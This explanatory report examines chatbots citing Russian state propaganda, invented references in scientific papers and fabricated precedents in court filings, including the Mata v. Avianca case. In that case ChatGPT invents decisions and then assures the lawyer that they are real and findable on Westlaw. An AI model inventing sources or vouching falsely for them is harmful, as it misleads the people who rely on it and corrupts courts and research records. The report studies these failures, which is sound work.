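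Switching to ordinary search doesn't reliably avoid state propaganda. In NPR's test, chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled media at similar rates. *SWARM* (2026) ran searches on twenty pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages to build a collection of 2,183 documents for training propaganda detectors. At least in English, someone who uses a search engine instead of a chatbot to avoid propaganda may be more likely to find a page that repeats falsehoods without challenging them. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools on unfamiliar subjects, and that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer.

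### Why the rates differ

Two further audits show how much the results depend on the choice of questions. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Some were lurid, such as the claim that Ukraine puts soldiers' bodies in meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6 percent of answers endorsed such claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate.

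Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes a much larger audit. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary reporting on Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent of the answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

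| Audit | Questions | What counted against the chatbot | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 claims in neutral, leading and malign wording | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, mostly obscure | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned source | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
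| NPR | 15 claims in neutral and leading wording | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| GDI | Claims found in data voids | Repeating the claim, even to question it | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Thousands of questions; this rate is for those drawn from propaganda | Agreeing with the Kremlin's narrative | Under 10% |

The earlier audits' selection of questions matters more than their small size, which Greene and Shapiro give as the main reason those audits overstated the problem. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a small sample gives an imprecise rate that is as likely to be too low as too high, and the smallest audit in the table has the lowest rate. NewsGuard and GDI looked for claims that were likely to cause trouble, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users meet them.

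The wording of the question also matters. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of ten chatbots answered as if Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which he had not. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and told the chatbots to begin with a yes or no, which draws attention to whether the claim is true. Users ask both kinds of question, and people who already believe a story are most likely to ask why it happened.

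The same answer can pass or fail depending on the scoring rules. When GDI asked Claude about Volnoye, Claude reported the Russian ministry's claim, named the source and added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI counted this as repeating the claim. NewsGuard might have done the same under its 2025 rules, which treated a false claim with only a warning as misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues would probably have counted the answer as not supporting the claim, which seems more accurate for a reader who takes in the warning.

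Newer models may explain part of the improvement between NewsGuard's 2025 audits and NPR's test, but the questions and chatbots changed too. In June 2026, the Institute of the Estonian Language released a benchmark that used the same questions for every model. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* (2026), the institute tested 60 models with 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives, in three languages and in neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 95.2, and Mistral's models were in the bottom third. BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian news report on the benchmark, stressed that propaganda-style prompts could still steer many models.

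Another Claude model marked the answers, which might have biased the marks towards Claude models, although disinformation experts at Propastop checked its marking. The tested models had no web search, so the benchmark measures what they learned in training, whereas GDI tested what happens when a model looks up something it can't have learned. A model can do well on the familiar narratives and still repeat a new false claim about a village.

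### What the companies object to

Google told NPR that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. The objection about rarity is fair when estimating how often users see propaganda, and Greene and Shapiro's lower rate for ordinary questions supports it. It is a weaker defence of the answers themselves, since many people ask about a false story once it spreads. The companies know what people ask, and publishing totals by topic would help to show how common these questions are.

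OpenAI objected that the model tested in the Demos study had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT, and had since been retired. Mistral objected that Demos had tested a raw model without the safeguards of its finished product. These points limit what the study shows about the companies' own chatbots, but other businesses build products on developer versions, and their customers may get the answers those versions give.

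Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies data for blocking false claims. But keeping the questions secret can prevent companies from fixing only the answers being tested. After NPR shared its failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Anyone who repeated NPR's test with the same questions would see an improvement even if the systems handled new falsehoods no better.

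### Propaganda that doesn't hide its origin

Chatbots draw more on outlets that openly belong to the Russian state than on the Pravda network, which gets much of the attention. Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga asked four AI applications 54 questions around Latvia's October 2026 election, in Latvian, Russian and English. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarises the 18,263 answers. The Pravda network accounted for 1 percent of the references to hostile sources. Russia's foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik appeared much more often. The most cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language site in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives.

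The language of the question made a large difference. In Russian, 34.6 percent of answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4 percent in Latvian. A similar study of Sweden's election found such sources in 20.9 percent of Russian answers but under 1 percent of those in Swedish, Arabic and Somali, so the problem there was specific to Russian, not common to minority languages. But according to Ridl's *Informational policy*, an October 2025 audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found that language had only a marginal effect. That audit asked about different topics, so the size of the effect may depend on the topic.

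These figures count the sources that chatbots cited, and most of the checkable factual answers in the Latvian study were accurate. In one case, Claude cited Russia's election commission for a description of Latvia's voting system. Even if that answer was right, it could lend the commission false authority on Latvian elections. Only 5.4 percent of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such. When asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, chatbots cited Kremlin-linked sources in as many as 80 percent of answers, so a Russian speaker in Riga who asked that question would often get such a source without being told what it was.

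The EU blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned state outlets. One reason may be that state propaganda is easier to access than independent journalism. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out that premium newspapers in democracies usually charge readers or block AI crawlers, while Russian, Chinese, Turkish and Qatari state media do neither. A paywall can therefore leave a chatbot with few reliable sources on a subject that journalists have covered well.

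One remedy is to block known propaganda sites, which GDI tried on Claude with a list of 191. This reduced the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test was too small to detect a modest effect. In May 2025, NewsGuard similarly found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same stories from other propaganda outlets.

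## References in scientific papers to works that do not exist

The Russian outlets that chatbots cited in these audits are real, so a suspicious reader could open their pages and judge them. Chatbots can also make up sources, and thousands of scientific papers now cite works that do not exist.

A reference lends authority because it suggests that someone has already established the claim and that the writer citing it has read the work. A sentence about a drug's side effects seems better supported when a surgeon's name, a journal and a year follow it, and few readers will look up the article.

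References also make hallucination easier to measure, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't, and large databases list most existing works. The propaganda audits, by contrast, differed on whether an answer with a caveat counted as false.

### Counting only the excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of their four collections consist of preprints: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth is a random tenth of recent papers from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

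Their software searched for each reference's title in an index built from two scholarly databases and found a match for 95.1 percent. Many of the rest weren't academic works or had titles the software had misread. The researchers used a language model to remove the non-academic items and corrected the titles, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. They then searched for these in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a clear record there or if several papers cited the same title.

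Many of the references that still matched nothing are probably real. For example, a conference paper from 1983 may not be in any database. Papers written before ChatGPT have unmatched references too, and the share of references that were unmatched stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated that share as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

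Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the papers posted in one month contain a million references. Before language models, 1.0 percent of references matched nothing, and now 1.3 percent do:

excess = 1.3% − 1.0% = 0.3%

estimated hallucinated references = 0.3% × 1,000,000 = 3,000

In this example, the method can't identify which 3,000 of the 13,000 unmatched references are hallucinated. The figure of 3,000 also depends on the ordinary error rate having stayed at 1.0 percent. The correct figure would be 2,000 if authors had started to cite more obscure works and the rate had risen to 1.1 percent, or 4,000 if better databases had lowered it to 0.9 percent. Small changes in the ordinary rate have a large effect on the estimate because the excess is also small.

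The real excess had reached these levels by August 2025:

| Collection | Excess unmatched references | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections for all of 2025. That number is less exact than it looks, because they assumed that the trend up to August continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total also comes from PubMed Central, whose count appears to be scaled up from the one-tenth sample.

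The researchers think the true number is higher, because they checked only titles and would have missed a real title with invented authors. Their last step could also miss an invented work that several papers had cited. Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that papers cite but that do not exist. A researcher who looks up a suspicious reference there may find an entry for it and conclude that the work is real.

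Such references rarely made up most of a paper's reference list. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references matched nothing rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a small proportion of unmatched references rose by 3.6 points. We would expect this if authors mix a chatbot's suggestions with references they found themselves and don't check every one.

### Who makes the errors and who gets the credit

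Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing hallucinated references with other papers from the same time and field. The last authors on the affected papers, who in many fields are the senior researchers, had published fewer papers before 2023 than those in the comparison group, by 62 percent on arXiv, 73 percent on SSRN and 27 percent in PubMed Central. Small teams and single authors also had higher rates of hallucinated references. An experienced researcher is more likely to notice that a well-known colleague never wrote a cited paper, and a larger team has more people who might notice.

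By 2025 the less experienced authors had largely caught up in the number of papers they published. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI lets some inexperienced or careless researchers produce many inaccurate papers. But early-career researchers often increase their output faster than established ones, so part of the change might have happened without AI.

Many of the invented references on arXiv name authors who don't seem to exist either. Those that name real people tend to credit prominent ones, who had on average published 69 percent more papers and had 58 percent more citations than authors cited in comparable real references. The names were also somewhat more often male. It isn't clear how much this helps the people named, since a citation to a non-existent paper doesn't count towards any of their real ones.

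The real references in the affected papers also favoured prominent researchers. If chatbots suggested many of these references too, they may be shifting credit towards them, which no check for non-existent works would detect.

Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how Sarah S. Richardson, a professor who had seen hallucinated citations in her students' work, learned from a journal editor about one involving her own work.

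### What gets past the checks

Before a paper appears on arXiv, moderators screen it with the help of software. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, hallucinated references made up 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Still, an estimated 78.8 percent of all hallucinated references in submissions passed moderation. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and they probably stopped the rest because papers with invented references tend to have other faults.

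Journals removed few of the errors, though they have more time to look. The researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references were still there. The sample includes only preprints that journals later published, so it leaves out any that journals rejected because of their references.

A journal's prestige offers limited protection against nonexistent references. In PubMed Central, rates were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and clearly higher in the least influential tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11 to 0.24 percent with no consistent pattern.

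### A much smaller count from the same archive

In May 2026, The Lancet published *Fabricated citations*, a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. Topaz had nearly published an invented reference himself. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that an AI tool had added it to a commentary he was polishing. He knew about hallucination and had checked all the references, but he missed the invented one, and the journal's editor caught it.

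His team examined 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

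Topaz's figure of one paper in 277, or 0.36 percent, is a share of papers, so it can't be compared directly with Zhao and colleagues' 0.27 percent for the same archive, which is a share of references. The papers in Zhao's sample had about 51 references each, so 0.27 percent works out at roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the 51 per 10,000 papers that Topaz's team found at the end of 2025.

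Much of the gap probably comes from how Topaz's team searched. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, gives every article it lists a number. The team's software checked whether the article with the number attached to each reference matched the reference's title. If it didn't, the software searched four databases for the title, and the team counted the reference as fabricated if none had it. This method could therefore catch an invented reference only if the reference carried another article's number.

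This left about 29 million of the 126 million references unverified. If fabrications were equally common among those, including them would add less than a third to the count. But an invented article has no PubMed number, so fabrications are probably much more common among the references the team left out. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) described one possible example, a materials science article with nine apparently invented references whose identifiers led nowhere, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

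Topaz's team estimated that 91 percent of the 4,046 references they flagged, or about 3,700, were fabricated. But as Practical Neurology points out, they didn't estimate how many they had missed, so their count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues estimated the total, but their figure could be too high if ordinary matching errors also increased after 2022. Both methods show a steep rise from mid-2024 despite their different weaknesses, so the increase is better established than the number of fabricated references.

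### Whether AI is the cause

In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain, a case that 李 and 梅 (2026) describe in *谁的锅？*. Most of the commentary's dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. Its authors explained that they had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. They may have started with real articles and ended up with false references because they used a chatbot for a job that ordinary reference software does reliably.

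In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked language models to supply it without searching the web. In 55.4 percent of the answers, the cited work didn't exist. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it still got the list of authors wrong about half the time, usually by giving the correct first author and inventing the others.

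In 50 of the passages, the reference that Zhao and colleagues removed was itself fabricated. The models rarely reproduced it and generally invented a different one. The test found little sign so far of a feedback loop the researchers worry about, in which models learn invented references from published papers.

The statistical evidence is weaker. Across arXiv's subfields, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.441 between signs of AI-assisted writing and hallucinated references, so AI use statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation in hallucinated references between subfields. Individual papers showed the same pattern. Careless authors may both use AI more and check their references less, so we can't tell from the correlation how many of the errors AI caused.

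It is also unclear why the steep rise began about 18 months after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper usually takes to get published. That is too short to explain all of it, and the delay is the same on arXiv, where papers don't wait for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with AI search and research assistants that gather references automatically. But searching should make a model less likely to invent a source, so this explanation needs testing.

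Topaz told 林 that his audit didn't establish a cause, and that paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts) and changes in journal indexing may have contributed. His team found the same two authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on topics as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. But paper mills can use chatbots too, so evidence of a mill isn't evidence against AI as the source of the references. Changes in what PubMed Central includes also wouldn't explain a similar rise on three preprint sites. AI is very probably the main cause of the increase, though nobody has measured its share.

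Inexperience with AI can't be the whole explanation either, because hallucinated references also appear in papers at language processing conferences, where many authors study language models for a living. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found such references in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences in the field in 2024 and 2025. Half of the papers came from the most recent conference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that final checks for a 2026 conference in the same field found hallucinated references in more than 100 accepted papers.

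Newer models invent fewer references. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated a 2023 test in which 55 percent of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely cited fake works. But in the test with 26 models, the five released in 2026 still invented 35.3 percent of the references. That test was probably harder because each passage called for a specific source, while a model writing a literature review can choose well-known works.

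One of the 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2 percent. This was partly because it declined to answer 52.1 percent of the time, and 21.3 percent of the references it did supply were fabricated. When the model declines, a researcher can search a database instead, but the references it supplies still need checking. Fabricated references already in print would remain even if models stopped producing new ones.

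### Bans and retractions

In May 2026 arXiv began to penalise authors who don't check what AI writes for them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the policy, 404 Media reported. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check, such as a hallucinated reference or a chatbot's leftover remark to its user. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference has to accept their work before arXiv will. Dietterich argued that if the authors haven't checked the AI's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

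Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Even if perfectly enforced, the rule might be disproportionate, since the same ban could apply to a student with one invented reference and to a paper mill with dozens.

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argued in The Lancet that journals should retract any published paper with a hallucinated reference. They think this would make authors check more carefully. An invented reference also shows that the authors cited a work they hadn't read. Topaz prefers a correction when only one or two references are false and the findings don't depend on them. About 91 percent of the affected papers his team found had one or two false references, though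 the team didn't assess how much each one mattered.

Topaz's position seems better for readers when the paper reports sound new data. Citing a nonexistent article in the introduction doesn't make a trial's results wrong, and a retraction can discard evidence from real patients, as happened with the Cureus paper on dark circles. The case for retraction is much stronger for a review article, which depends on the works it cites. Topaz told Retraction Watch about a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

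Reviews had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other articles. Reviews' longer reference lists may explain part of the difference. Doctors rely on guidelines that draw on reviews, so errors in reviews could affect treatment. Neither Topaz nor Zhao traced a fabricated reference through to a patient's treatment.

When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of the affected papers. One journal credited Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, with an article in Nature that he didn't write. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal still hadn't corrected the error. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the editors of one education journal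 couldn't explain how several invented references had got into their own editorial.

### Automated checks

Topaz's team wants journals to run automated checks on references before peer review. The Science journals already do this, and a spokesperson said the journals had not found invented references in any of their published papers. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers back to their authors if the references look suspicious, and usually rejects papers with many such references.

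Such checks produce many false alarms. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the first database search failed to match 4.9 percent of references, while the excess on arXiv was only 0.39 percent. At that rate of failed matches, a check would flag two or three references in a typical paper with 50, most of them real works or non-academic sources. A journal that automatically rejected every paper with a flagged reference would turn away many honest authors.

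*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, found 17 references that combined a real title with false details, so a search by title alone would not catch them. It recommends tools that show why a reference looks suspicious and leave the decision to a person.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains how AI search tools for researchers can also prevent a model from inventing references. A tool retrieves real papers and gives each a label, and the model cites the labels as it writes. Ordinary software then checks that every label belongs to a retrieved paper and fills in the authors, title and journal from the database. If a label doesn't match, the model has to try again.

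Tay tested 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. An automated checker flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real. The test was small, though two earlier studies of similar tools also found almost no invented references. A researcher who refuses all AI help with references therefore gives up a fairly reliable way to find real papers.

None of these checks shows that a paper supports the claim it is cited for. A model can cite a real study of mice as evidence about people and still get every detail of the reference right. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented references and harder to detect. Some newer tools compare the claim with the full text of the cited paper, but they can also make mistakes, so the author still has to read the paper.

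## Invented precedents in court filings

Readers of a scientific paper may never look up an invented reference, but opposing lawyers have every reason to look for mistakes in a court filing, and a judge has to rule on it. Even so, courts around the world have written more than two thousand decisions about filings that relied on material an AI system apparently made up, most often earlier rulings that don't exist.

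In the United States, Britain and many other countries, courts have to follow what a higher court has already decided on the same question, and a decision from another region can still persuade them. Lawyers call such a decision a precedent, and the rule the earlier court applied is its holding. A citation shows where to find the decision. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, compare inventing a precedent to making up a law in order to win.

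### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued after the two-year limit set by a treaty, the Montreal Convention. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended that limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what Schwartz did next.

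Schwartz usually worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT and thought it was "a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and its answer supported the argument but cited no cases. He then asked for case law in support, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. Schwartz did not ask whether the argument was right in any of the prompts that Castel quotes.

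Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca had read it for style but hadn't looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the decisions cited in the filing. The court couldn't find several of them either, and in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

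Schwartz supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real judges and had a docket number, but the story made no sense. It began as a claim over one man's death and turned into a complaint by another man whose flight was overbooked. A second excerpt, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

Schwartz had tried to look up *Varghese* but couldn't find it. He told the court he had assumed that ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere. He also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases.

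He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked this. In May he implied that the answers had reassured him before he submitted the cases to the court. In June he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the cases were fake. Either way, the question was a poor check because the answer came from the same system that had made up *Varghese*. A Westlaw search is a real check because Westlaw's records don't depend on what ChatGPT wrote.

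On 22 June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge named as having written one of the invented decisions. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after others questioned the cases. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the mistake in March or April.

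### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them in the United States. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, attributed the errors in 885 of the US entries to people representing themselves and in 587 to lawyers. Most of the rest involved experts, judges or prosecutors.

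In October 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University found 160 US cases involving people without a lawyer and 114 involving lawyers (*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*). People representing themselves made up 58 percent of those two groups, and their share had barely changed a year later, at 60 percent.

Charlotin includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. In 466 of the 587 US entries for lawyers, the database doesn't name the AI tool, so AI's role is often inferred from the kind of error. That inference is usually reasonable, but Liu and colleagues point to a made-up citation in a US case from 2009, long before chatbots could write a legal brief.

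The database grew from about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,203 on 19 October 2026, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Of those, 1,264 date from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, so part of the growth must come from more than 200 older decisions that Charlotin added after December. Still, courts issued more of these decisions in under ten months of 2026 than in all the earlier years together.

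Even a perfect list of decisions wouldn't show how often filings contain invented material. The number of listed decisions depends on three things:

listed decisions = filings × share with invented material × share of those that reach the list

Suppose, for illustration, that people file 100,000 documents, 1 percent contain invented material, and people catch and report a tenth of those, which puts 100 entries on the list. If the number of filings and the share of errors reported both double, the list will have 400 entries, even though each filing is no more likely to contain invented material.

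Both changes are probably happening. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million US federal filings, found that the share of civil cases brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.33 to 16.94 percent after generative AI became widespread. In two types of case where the rise was especially large, a test of writing style flagged 13.9 percent of recent complaints from people without a lawyer as consistent with AI drafting, after allowing for false alarms. Lawyers and judges also now know what to look for and have software to help. In one Kansas case, the court warned a man without establishing whether his brief contained hallucinations, and Charlotin's checking program then found at least two.

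### Real cases that don't support the claim

Charlotin separates invented cases from false quotations and from real cases that a filing misdescribes. The fake *Varghese* decision contained all three:

| Error | Example in *Varghese* | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, whose citation leads to a case about Maxwell House | Look up the citation |
| False quotation | Words about the Montreal Convention that do not appear in a real Supreme Court decision | Search the decision for the words |
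| Misdescribed case | *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about punishing lawyers' misconduct, cited on bankruptcy | Read the decision and compare it with the claim |

A misdescribed case is the hardest of these to catch because it passes the quick checks. The case exists, its name matches its citation, and there may be no quotation to search for. Somebody has to read the decision, which can run to dozens of pages, and judge whether it supports the claim. Honest lawyers also stretch precedents in their clients' favour, so it isn't always clear whether a reading is generous or false. According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for.

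In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the other side's brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. Richard Rollo, who had signed the brief, filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. Brinsa notes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo's clients won the fee dispute anyway.

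Software can help check citations. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real appeal briefs and gave AI models tools for searching legal databases. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 95.2 percent of the altered quotations and 83.2 percent of the false descriptions. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports earlier results in which GPT-5 caught every non-existent case, but only about 83 percent of altered quotations and 84 percent of false descriptions. False descriptions are thus clearly harder for software to catch than invented cases, but they may not be harder to catch than altered quotations.

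GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8 percent of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Half of the extracts from briefs had errors, and ordinary briefs presumably have fewer, so an even larger share of the alarms would be false in ordinary use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in a different system, was correct on 76.1 percent of the passages it flagged but caught only 62.8 percent of the errors.

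### Why lawyers still don't check

Pfefferkorn looked up the 129 firms and government offices behind her 114 cases. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40 percent were firms with two to 25 lawyers. She suggests that these lawyers have heavy caseloads and too little support, which makes AI tools tempting and checking difficult. But she also notes that small practices dominate the American legal profession. Without knowing what share of all court filings small practices produce, we can't tell whether they make these mistakes more often than large firms do.

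404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects lawyers' excuses from court records, including IT trouble, family emergencies, illness and careless assistants. One lawyer said he hadn't known that generative AI often makes up legal sources. The lawyers were facing punishment, so some may have exaggerated their ignorance. Castel rejected Schwartz's claim that until May 2023 he couldn't imagine ChatGPT inventing cases, because Schwartz had already failed to find two of them.

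Warnings can help people who don't know that chatbots make things up, but Rollo already knew. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees and required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking their work. LoDuca had similarly trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. When several people share a task, each can assume that another has checked the work, and training about hallucination doesn't correct that assumption.

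Checking can also be expensive. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search, according to Liu and colleagues, and free ones have gaps. In the researchers' test, 132 genuine citations returned no result in CourtListener, a free database of US decisions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. Someone without a lawyer who trusted Gemini's answer might delete a real precedent that could have won the case.

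### Tools made for lawyers

Legal publishers sell research tools that look up real decisions before answering. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several of these in 2024 and found that they hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites this result. The study counted as hallucinations both false statements and citations to real sources that didn't support the answer, so the figures don't show how often the tools invented cases. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the researchers tested what appear to be older versions, so the result is best read as a measure of past performance.

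Recent court cases show that the problem persists. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. In October 2026, another court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. But court cases can't show how often the current tools make mistakes, because nobody reports the correct answers.

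In a newer test of general-purpose models, Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft the same 92 legal documents. About 25 percent of the citations from the early models were false, meaning that the case didn't exist or had the wrong name. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases in each document and chose less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

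Demir's October 2026 test measures whether a model can recognise that the right precedent is missing. Each question gave a passage from a court opinion and several possible holdings for the case cited in the passage. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none". Six language models chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. Most were low-cost models, and all ran with little or no extended reasoning, so the strongest models might do better.

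Demir also tried accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a second, much cheaper model agreed. This cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of questions, but raised the share of questions that a person reviewed unnecessarily from 3 to 12.7 percent. For a lawyer, avoiding a false citation is usually worth a few extra searches. The method works better than asking one chatbot twice, as Schwartz did, because two models don't always make the same mistakes.

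### When the court uses AI too

If a lawyer doesn't check a filing, the opposing lawyers or the judge may still catch any errors in it, unless they are also relying on AI. In June 2026, a US judge found that lawyers on both sides of a case had relied on AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

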